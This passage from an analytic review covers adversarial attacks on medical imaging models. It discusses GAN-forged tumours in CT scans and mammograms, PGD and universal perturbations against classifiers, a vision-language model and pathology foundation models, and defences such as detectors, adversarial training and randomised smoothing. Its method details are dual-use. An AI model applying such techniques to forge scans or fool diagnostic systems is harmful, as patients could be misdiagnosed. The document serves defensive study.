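### When the image shows the wrong disease

An attacker can also change what an image shows, for example by adding a tumour to a scan. Strictly speaking, the result is not an adversarial example, because the image's content has changed. If a model and a radiologist both find the tumour, both have read the altered scan correctly.

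#### Tumours in CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to add and remove lung cancer in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. In a GAN, one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to recognise them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre, and a generator fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A generator trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across fills it with a tumour, while one trained on harmless spots under 3 mm fills it with healthy-looking lung. The software then adds noise to hide the blurring and pastes the cube back.

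Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty scans had cancers added, 30 had real cancers removed, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged that about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Mirsky and colleagues write that the radiologists declared 94% of the patients with removed tumours healthy, but the paper's patient-by-patient results add up to 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. One radiologist noticed some noise where a tumour had been, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

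The researchers then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed nine of 15 readings (60%) where cancers had been added and 13 of 15 (87%) where cancers had been removed. (The paper also gives 70% and 90%, which appear to include an AI model that the attack always fooled.) The warning clearly helped with added cancers, but the drop for removed ones could easily be due to chance.

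Removals are probably harder to catch because an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves what looks like ordinary lung. The warned radiologists spotted 2 of the 30 removals they judged, and wrongly reported removals in 5 places where nothing had been removed.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a cruder forgery, using software to paste real tumours from other patients into ten scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern. One of the radiologists recognised all ten scans as fake, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

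#### Training readers on mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether practice helps clinicians notice altered mammograms (breast X-rays) more than a warning does. They used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from others. Their classifier had been right about 363 of the original images, and it changed its answer on 251 (69.1%) of the altered versions. It did so for 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

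Five breast radiologists judged whether each of 436 images was real, when half were fake. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, before judging 440 new images.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted before training | After | Real images recognised before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
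| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The readers' average accuracy across real and fake images was 64% both before and after the training, so Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that it showed promise is generous. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also called many more real images fake, which is what happens when a reader simply becomes more suspicious. Reader 5 got worse at spotting fakes.

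Even Reader 4 would have trouble in a clinic, where fakes are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms are fake. At their post-training rates, Reader 4 would catch seven of the fakes and raise about 500 false alarms. A hospital could not investigate every alarm, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

The radiologists judged only whether each image was real or fake, so these figures don't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They saw the images at about half the original resolution or less, without earlier mammograms and clinical notes, which might have helped.

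#### Forgeries without a specially trained network

Mirsky and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had to train their own generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave a normal chest X-ray to a general-purpose image model from OpenAI or Google and asked it to add a disease. Four radiologists recognised only 34% of the results as AI-generated, compared with 56% when the models worked from text alone. They wrongly suspected 7.6% of real X-rays of being AI-generated.

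The altered X-rays had an average structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.61 to 0.68 compared with the normal ones. They would have failed a cut-off of 0.85, yet radiologists missed most of them. SSIM measures how similar an image is to its original, which a reader who has never seen the original can't judge.

When the radiologist saw the missed fakes again, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But a hospital would rarely have a suitable real image for comparison.

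Clinicians spot fake images somewhat better when they suspect that some are fake. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at a mixture of real and entirely synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the purpose of the study, seven of the radiologists (41%) noticed that something was wrong (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*). Once they knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% of the images correctly. Years of experience made no difference.

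### Software without a reader, and readers who defer

Human review can stop a perturbation attack because the disease is still visible to the reader. Zhou and colleagues argue that such attacks may be easy for an expert to catch, since the software's answer won't match the image. But an expert has to see the image in time. In autonomous retinal screening, specialists see only the patients whom the software refers, so they can catch a false alarm but not retinopathy that the software missed. In chest X-ray triage, the radiologist may read the film too late to help a patient with a large collapsed lung.

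A reader who trusts the software offers less protection than the reader studies suggest. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find the disease in 90% of the attacked X-rays, but accepts the software's "normal" without a proper look in 40% of cases. The radiologist would miss that 40% plus a tenth of the remaining 60%, or 46% of the diseased patients. Pal and colleagues warn that wrong output can steer a reader's attention away from a finding. They asked only whether the clinician's reading of the image changed, so their 95.9% is weak evidence of how often a doctor would overrule a confident wrong answer.

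Even a careful, independent reader needs evidence from outside the image to detect a forged tumour. A dermatologist can look at the mole itself, and an ophthalmologist can examine the eye again. For a lung nodule, the usual next step is another scan to see whether it has grown, but if the malicious software is still on the hospital's network, it can alter that scan too. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could control the size of the added nodule, which would let an attacker make it appear to grow between visits. A biopsy would expose the fake, but it is invasive, and nobody has a reason to order one if the attacker has removed a real tumour.

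## Experiments on detecting attacks and hardening models

A perturbation too faint for a person to notice may still leave traces that software can measure. Some researchers have built detectors that use these traces to flag images before anyone relies on the diagnosis. Others have tried to harden the diagnostic models so that the perturbation no longer changes the diagnosis.

### Detectors that use a network's internal features

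Ma and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded on nearly every image at 1/255, found that software could easily recognise the attacked images. They attacked the images their classifiers had classified correctly, then recorded 128 features from a late layer of the network for both the altered and unaltered versions. These features are numbers the network computes on the way to its diagnosis. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to tell altered images from unaltered ones, and tested it on new images.

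They compared this detector with three others. One works from rounded versions of the same features. Another uses kernel density, which measures how close an image lies to training images of the class that the network assigned to it:

KD = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ² )

Here z is the tested image's list of features, zᵢ is the list for one of n training images, and σ is a constant that sets how fast a training image's contribution falls with distance. If σ is 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes only 0.0001. An attacked image that lies far from genuine members of its new class gets a density near zero.

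The last detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is higher when an image's nearest neighbours are all at similar distances from it. Neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 give a value of 3.3, while neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 give 19. Attacked images are expected to have high LID.

The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image above a random clean one.

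| Detector | Retina: FGSM | Retina: PGD | Chest X-ray: FGSM | Chest X-ray: PGD | Skin: FGSM | Skin: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Rounded features | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.865 | 0.955 |
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LID | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.648 | 0.927 |

The paper's headline figure of "over 98%" holds for the deep features and kernel density detectors but not for the other two. Ma and colleagues write that detectors like these often score below 0.80 against FGSM or BIM on everyday photographs.

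They also trained a detector on FGSM or PGD alone and tested it on the other three attacks. The AUROC was 1.000 every time, but they trained and tested on the same underlying images, so the detector had already seen every clean test image, which probably inflated the score. On new skin images, the deep-feature detector had reached only 0.987 to 0.998, even though it had trained on the same kinds of attack. Still, the result suggests that the four attacks leave similar traces, which makes sense because they all follow the same network's gradients.

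#### Why the attacked images stood out

Ma and colleagues base their explanation on the simple patterns that medical images produce inside the network. An everyday photograph activates a large area of a late layer, which makes the effect of a small distortion hard to distinguish. A medical image activates only a small area, so activity elsewhere is easier to notice. Their maps of the image regions behind each answer are consistent with this explanation. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, so it stayed on the animal. In the medical examples, the focus moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

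These maps cover only a few images. The explanation also can't be complete for chest X-rays, because nearly all the X-rays the classifier got right were probably of healthy lungs, which have no lesion for the focus to move away from. The strength of the attacks may also have helped the detectors. FGSM, the weakest attack, was the hardest to detect in nearly every row of the table, so repeated steps may push the features further from those of genuine images.

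Detectors tend to fail against attackers who take them into account. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) say this of an earlier feature-based detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. Ma and colleagues did not test their detector against such an attacker.

### Detecting an attack by adding noise

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's own detector needs no training. It adds random noise to the image, runs both versions through the diagnostic model and compares the two probabilities. If they differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image. The threshold is

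θ = 2 · std(t)

where t stands for the changes that the same noise causes on clean images and std is their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the threshold is 0.08. A clean image whose probability moves from 0.90 to 0.87 passes, while an attacked one that moves from 0.70 to 0.35 sets off the alarm.

The noise that worked best overall had a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks changed each value by at most 0.01, or 2.55 levels. The researchers reason that this noise is large compared with the adversarial perturbation but small compared with the image.

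That can't be the whole reason. In the linear classifier from the first section, noise of this strength would shift the score by about 0.012, while the attack shifted it by 1.5, so the classifier would still give the wrong answer. The detector must depend on the nonlinearity of a real network. The attack probably moves the image into a small region that the network misclassifies, and random noise tends to move it out.

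One study tested three networks on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans. On average, a detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. It did worst on retinal photographs, where it caught 91.9% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.7% of clean ones.

The test conditions favoured the detector. The researchers left out images that the model had misread and attacks that had failed. When they kept all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection fell to 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does no harm. The attacks were also mild, since each stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. The strength of the noise is a more practical problem, because the best setting was 0.01 for DeepFool but 0.02 to 0.05 for the other attacks, and a hospital can't know which attack to expect.

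Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that nobody can craft an attack that takes the detector into account, but they did not test this.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose someone attacks one image in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of attacked images but wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Among 10,000 images, it would flag about 200 clean ones and usually the attacked one, so an alarm would have less than a 0.5% chance of being real. A clinic that takes 100 images a day would get about two false alarms a day and a true one about every three and a half months.

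To raise no more than one false alarm for each true one, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 clean images. None of these tests was large enough to show a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its real rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Ma and colleagues' largest test used about 1,940 clean retinal photographs, so even with no false alarms it could rule out only rates above about 1 in 650. Their skin test, with about 94 clean images, could rule out only rates above about 1 in 30. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, a developer would need to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm.

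Such a detector could still be useful if its alarms only prompt a person to read the image. Two extra readings a day add little work and may also catch ordinary errors. But an alarm is almost useless as evidence of tampering. A hash, a short code computed from the original file that changes if anyone alters a pixel, is much better for that purpose.

### Adversarial training

The most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

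min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ], with every pixel of x′ within ε of x

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. The attack, usually PGD, searches for the altered image x′ with the highest loss, and training then changes the weights θ to lower the loss on that image. The developer has to recompute the attacks throughout training because every change to the weights creates new weak points. With seven PGD steps, each round of training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

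A linear classifier shows why a hardened model may do worse on clean images. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.004 brighter in diseased images than in healthy ones, on a 0 to 1 scale. That is weak evidence, but thousands of such pixels add up, and an ordinary model uses them all. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can darken this one in diseased images and brighten it in healthy ones. The pixel is then on average 0.016 darker in diseased images, so it becomes evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore every pixel whose average difference is below 0.02, including many that carry real information. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much of the evidence for a disease comes from such small differences.

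#### An early test on all three applications

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hardened models for melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and 14 chest diseases. They tried standard adversarial training and two variants. The first varied the attack budget and number of steps during training, because training with a single budget gives little protection if the budget is small and lowers accuracy if it is large. The second penalized the model for answering differently on clean and attacked images, with more weight on images it tended to misclassify. The table gives accuracy; the attacks used four PGD steps and a budget of 4/255 on an unstated pixel scale.

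| Model and test images | Melanoma | Retinopathy | 14 chest diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, attacked | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| Varied budgets, attacked | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| Extra weight on errors, attacked | 82.8% | 34.0% | – |

Hardening was clearly inadequate for retinopathy. The other results look much better, but an attack with only four steps is a weak test. An undefended ResNet-50 for melanoma was still 36% accurate under the same attack, whereas Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 was only 0.43% accurate under PGD with 20 steps and a nominal perturbation budget a quarter as large.

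Xu and colleagues also don't report the hardened models' accuracy on unaltered images, and the melanoma figure may only mean that the model calls every lesion benign. Such a model would score about 80% under any attack if 80% of the test lesions were benign. It would also give the same answer however an image was distorted. After hardening with varied budgets, the melanoma model never changed its answer as they gradually blurred, tilted or otherwise distorted an image, whereas the ordinary model had changed its answer 9.5% of the time.

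Their other figures suggest that the test set was about that lopsided. Under a weaker attack, the ordinary melanoma model had an accuracy of 10.8% and an AUC of 0.067. If they computed the AUC from yes-or-no answers, as Ma and colleagues seem to have done, the shares of melanomas and benign lesions that the model classified correctly add up to 13.4%. An accuracy of 10.8% is then possible only if one class made up at least about 80% of the images. They don't report how many melanomas the hardened model found, so it is unclear whether it had stopped finding them. The chest X-ray result raises the same doubt, because most of the 14 diseases are absent from any one X-ray.

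High accuracy after hardening was not unusual in work from this period. Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021) combined adversarial training with hand-designed measures of texture and shape, and reported 99% accuracy on retinal photographs in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*. They flipped and rotated 1,000 original images to make a dataset of 6,497. If copies of one photograph end up in both the training and the test images, a model can score well by recognising the photograph.

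#### When clean accuracy survives

The loss on clean images varies from task to task. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared seven training methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Their own method trains on attacked images and adds a second term to the loss:

L(θ, x′, y) + λ · JSD( p(x), p(x_aug), p(x′) )

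Here p is the model's answer, x_aug is a copy with an ordinary change such as higher contrast, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's answers for the original, the copy and the attacked image differ, and is zero if all three match. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on the high-contrast copy and 0.3 on the attacked image, the JSD is about 0.16.

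None of the methods that used attacked images lost accuracy on clean chest X-rays. Standard adversarial training was the most accurate under strong attacks, three to five percentage points ahead of the new method. But it gave no protection against changes in contrast, which reduced its accuracy as much as an ordinary model's. The new method protected against both, which probably matters more to a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. Both methods lost some accuracy on clean ultrasound images.

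Mammograms seemed hard to attack even without a defence, and for most attack strengths, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by five points or less. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high resolution makes an attack harder. The way they measured perturbations may explain part of the mammograms' apparent resistance. If they limited the straight-line distance between the whole original and altered images, as their description suggests, the same limit allows about a fifth as much change per pixel on a 1,024 × 1,024 mammogram as on a 225 × 225 X-ray when the change is spread evenly.

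### Does the architecture matter?

Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan (2025) tested five network designs on skin images in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, and the results differed widely between designs. They trained each design twice, once normally and once on attacks from ten PGD steps with a budget of 2/255. They tested the models on 660 images with a budget of 4/255, again without stating the pixel scale. The strongest test used AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. The table gives the models' accuracy.

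| Architecture | Ordinary, clean | Hardened, clean | Hardened, FGSM | Hardened, PGD | Hardened, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

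Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt, a recent design that borrows ideas from vision transformers, is much easier to defend than the other models, and that small networks built for phones are especially vulnerable.

Something went wrong with several of the other models, though. Three were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, even though an attack should lower accuracy. The hardened ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.39 on clean images, both worse than guessing, so a clinic could not use either model regardless of how it performed under attack.

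One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages collected during training. If those averages come from attacked images, they may not suit clean ones. ConvNeXt uses a different kind of normalisation, and its results fall steadily as the attacks get stronger, as expected. If batch normalisation is the cause, ConvNeXt's lead would come partly from a training problem that the other designs share and developers might be able to fix. Neethunath and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the ranking.

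The ConvNeXt result is more believable on its own. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 percentage points and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.7% to 73.8%.

Ma and colleagues blamed the weakness of medical models on their size but didn't test this. In Xu and colleagues' results for undefended melanoma models, accuracy under attack fell with depth within the ResNet family, from 36% for ResNet-50 to 25% for ResNet-101 and 15% for ResNet-152. This fits Ma and colleagues' explanation, but VGG19, which has several times as many weights as ResNet-50, did best at 53%, so the number of weights can't explain the differences. The attack was also weak, and a stronger one might have reduced the accuracy of all four models to zero.

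### A hardened vision-language model

Later work applied adversarial training to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical image, including retinal photographs, skin images and X-rays. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a public model with four billion weights, and trained one version to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first.

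For the reasoning version, they added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a separate model scores the reasoning in each. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − r̄) / s

where r is its score, r̄ the average for the group and s the standard deviation. If four answers score 6, 5, 5 and 4, their values of A are 1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2, so the model learns to write more like the best one and less like the worst. In the hardened version, PGD alters the image to lower the expected score, and the model has to learn to reason well anyway.

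| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Medical training, direct answer | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Medical training, reasoning first | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Hardened, direct answer | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Hardened, reasoning first | 91.5% | 84.45% |

Hardening lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three percentage points, but the hardened model that answers directly did slightly better than the unhardened version on clean retinal photographs and X-rays. Under attack, the hardened reasoning model was 84.45% accurate, compared with about 25% without hardening.

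The attack was probably not very strong. The ordinary models did about as well as guessing, which is right 25% of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options, whereas white-box PGD usually drives an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero. Pramana and colleagues do not give the budget of the test attack. In training, they perturbed the numbers that the model computes from its input, not the pixels, so the training budget can't be converted into grey levels. They tested no other kind of attack.

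They suggest that explicit reasoning makes the model more robust, because the hardened reasoning version did about two points better under attack. But that version also had an extra stage of adversarial training, which may explain the difference. Without hardening, the reasoning version did slightly worse under attack.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could overturn it. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the model and returns the most common answer.

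The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy images. Around the original image is a cloud of noisy copies, and around an altered version is another. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap so much that the winning answer can't lose its majority, however cleverly the attacker chose the change. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

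σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer, and p_B is the share that give the next most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, such as 0 for a half and about 2.05 for 98%. R is a straight-line distance measured across all the pixel values together.

If σ is 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, and 98% of the noisy copies give one answer and 2% another, R is 0.125 × (2.05 + 2.05), or about 0.51. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, alters each value by about a third of a grey level. An FGSM perturbation of one full level per value has a length of 1.52, so this certificate would not cover it. The noise is much larger than the change it protects against. It typically moves each value by about 64 levels, and the model has to recognise disease despite it.

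The certificate covers every possible change within R, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certified diagnosis can still be wrong, since a model that reliably misses a melanoma can have a large certified radius for "benign". The certificate does not cover larger changes, which include many harmless rotations and colour shifts. Because the software estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

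Pramana and colleagues present smoothing as half of their defence but report no certified radii. They say calculating them still takes a lot of computing power for large models. A classifier with 25 million weights can process a thousand noisy copies of an image fairly quickly, but a four-billion-weight model that writes out its reasoning would have to produce a thousand answers for every question.

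### Separate detectors for each kind of lesion

A retinal system can use several networks that each look for one type of damage and then combine their findings into a diagnosis, or it can use a single network that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis. In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) compared the two designs on altered photographs of eyes with referable retinopathy and found the single network significantly more susceptible to the alterations.

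Three of the study's nine authors worked for IDx, which made the retinal screening system IDx-DR. The FDA approved IDx-DR in the month the study appeared. These three had a commercial interest in how retinal systems compare, so it is more important that independent researchers repeat the test.

The result is plausible for attacks that hide disease. If a system has three lesion detectors and refers the patient when any of them finds something, an attack that fools each detector 30% of the time, independently, would fool all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But the same design would make false alarms easier to cause, because the attacker needs to set off only one detector. At the same 30% rate, that would happen 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Shah and colleagues started only from diseased eyes, so their test did not cover false alarms.

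Real detectors are unlikely to fail independently, especially if they share an architecture and training images. A fair comparison also needs an attack computed against the combined system, because testing it with images made to fool a single network shows only whether the attack transfers. Even if separate detectors don't improve security, they let a doctor check specific findings. If the software reports bleeding in one part of the retina, for example, an ophthalmologist can look for it there.

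## Other diagnostic images and signals

Most of the experiments so far used retinal photographs, skin images or chest X-rays. Studies of other inputs can show whether the weaknesses are specific to those three tasks. The most useful studies attack several kinds of input in the same way, because separate studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

### Eye scans and cancer scans

Yoo and Choi attacked models for three kinds of retinal image: standard photographs, ultra-widefield photographs (which show far more of the retina) and cross-sectional OCT scans. According to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), Yoo and Choi used FGSM against two-class models for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular oedema, and their results were similar to Ma and colleagues'. The paper gives no budgets or accuracies, so it supports only the broad conclusion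 that the weakness is not limited to standard photographs.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that white-box PGD attacks with a budget of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. Researchers had trained a VGG16 network for each kind of scan to decide whether a lesion was malignant, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. They also trained the same design on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday photographs, and on handwritten digits, and attacked those two models in the same way.

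| Images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD | Errors before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 71.9% | 13.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 99.0% | 0.9% |

The attack probably flipped nearly every answer on all three kinds of scan, although the MRI model looks the most fragile. An attack that pushes a two-class model away from its own answer, rather than from the correct one, turns right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones. If every answer flips, accuracy under attack equals the original error rate, and the results match this almost exactly. The CT model still scored 25.6% because it had made more mistakes before the attack, not because it was more robust.

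Mammograms were therefore no harder to attack than the other scans. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had found them surprisingly resistant, perhaps because they measured the size of the perturbation differently. (In both studies the attacker altered only faint pixel values, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed the tissue that the mammogram showed.)

The experiment also compares medical and everyday images more fairly than Ma and colleagues' did, because it used the same network design and attack throughout. The budget that defeated the medical models lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only 14 percentage points, and most attacks on that model failed until the budget passed 0.01. Medical models may therefore be easier to attack, but CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, and faint changes add up to more in a larger image. The pixel scale is also uncertain. A budget of 0.004 is one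 grey level on a 0 to 1 scale, but the researchers rescaled the medical images to unit variance, so the actual change may have been smaller than one grey level.

Another of their results could help clinics that face no attacker. When they removed the 20% of test images on which the model's answer flipped most easily, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points on CT, 3.7 on mammograms and 5.2 on MRI. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist, though setting aside the images on which the model is least confident would be simpler and might work just as well.

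### Tissue slides: two kinds of network

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A digital slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so the software cuts it into small tiles and combines the results. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, and tested them on 249 patients from another source. The table gives the AUROC under white-box PGD at three budgets. The hardened models had adversarial training.

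| Model | Clean | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Hardened ResNet | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Hardened vision transformer | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The ResNet was less accurate on stomach cancer before the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.782. The same three budgets reduced it to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000.

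In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tests on individual pathology tiles, the vision transformer withstood about six times as much change as the ResNet. PGD succeeded 14.4% of the time against the ResNet at the smallest perturbation budget and equally often against the transformer at the largest. That difference is less than one order of magnitude, but the paper concludes that vision transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust" and that pathology software should use them. The transformer also lost its lead in AUROC when the ResNet was adversarially trained, with the ResNet doing better at every budget in the table.

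The size of the budgets is a bigger problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of the three is 0.38 of a grey level, which would be lost to rounding when the image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. The next budget that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested was 0.1, about 25 grey levels.

At that budget, AutoAttack succeeded on 54.9% of tiles against the ResNet and 55.8% against the transformer. The Square attack, a black-box method that changes randomly placed squares, had the same success rates. Two such different attacks are unlikely to match by chance, so both probably fooled each model on every tile it had originally classified correctly. The transformer's advantage disappears somewhere between half a grey level and 25, but the experiment doesn't show where. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also cite work by Mahmood and colleagues that found vision transformers as susceptible to white-box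 attacks as convolutional networks.

In this comparison, the transformer resisted attacks better despite having many weights, which counts against Ma and colleagues' idea that size makes medical models vulnerable. More pretraining doesn't explain its resistance, because BiT, a relative of ResNet with more weights and more pretraining, did about as badly as the ordinary ResNet.

### One pattern against seven pathology models

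The universal patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed transferred poorly, fooling other architectures on only about 10% of chest X-rays. A single pattern transferred far better in pathology, where Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked foundation models in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on huge image collections so that others can build diagnostic tools on them.

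Like Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack, this one distorts the model's internal description of each tile and ignores the diagnosis. At each step, the algorithm leaves out random parts of the pattern and some of the gradient, so that the pattern doesn't depend too closely on one model.

Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on a model called UNI2-h, using 900 tiles, in about 13 minutes on a computer with a gaming graphics card. They tested it on tiles from 50 other patients. Each tile showed one of nine tissue types, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. UNI2-h's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%. Six other foundation models also did worse, although Wang and colleagues had not used them to compute the pattern. Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

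Perturbations fitted to individual tiles cut accuracy to 0% on those tiles but left it at 95.0% on new ones.

Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the universal pattern transferred so well. The seven models share a basic design, which cuts each tile into small squares, and they all rely on cell nuclei. The pattern contains dark spots that resemble nuclei. The nuclei probably matter more than the squares, because the pattern also worked on convolutional networks, which don't divide the image in this way. On another dataset, it took one of these networks, KimiaNet, from 92.8% to 46.9%. Bortsova and colleagues' pathology attacks between different architectures were much weaker, but their networks had learned from everyday photographs or only a small set of tissue images.

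Two features of the test favoured the attacker. The first was the large change allowed to each image. A formula in the preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, implies a limit of 20 grey levels out of 255, about eight times what Finlayson and colleagues probably allowed. Wang and colleagues call the changes visually imperceptible, but mention "clear visual perturbations" on one of the other datasets. Bortsova and colleagues could see much smaller changes on pathology images.

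The foundation models also kept their released weights, with only a linear classifier added on top. Pulfer and colleagues found that models for everyday images resisted attacks much better after all their weights were retrained, so a pathology product built that way might too.

Attacks on tiles also don't necessarily cause wrong diagnoses for whole slides. When Wang and colleagues added a pattern to every tile of whole slides, the accuracy of an AI assistant that answers questions about the slides fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. They say combining tiles does not smooth out the damage, but the drop was much smaller than on single tiles. However, accuracy on whole slides also started lower, so it had less room to fall.

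#### Defences against the pattern

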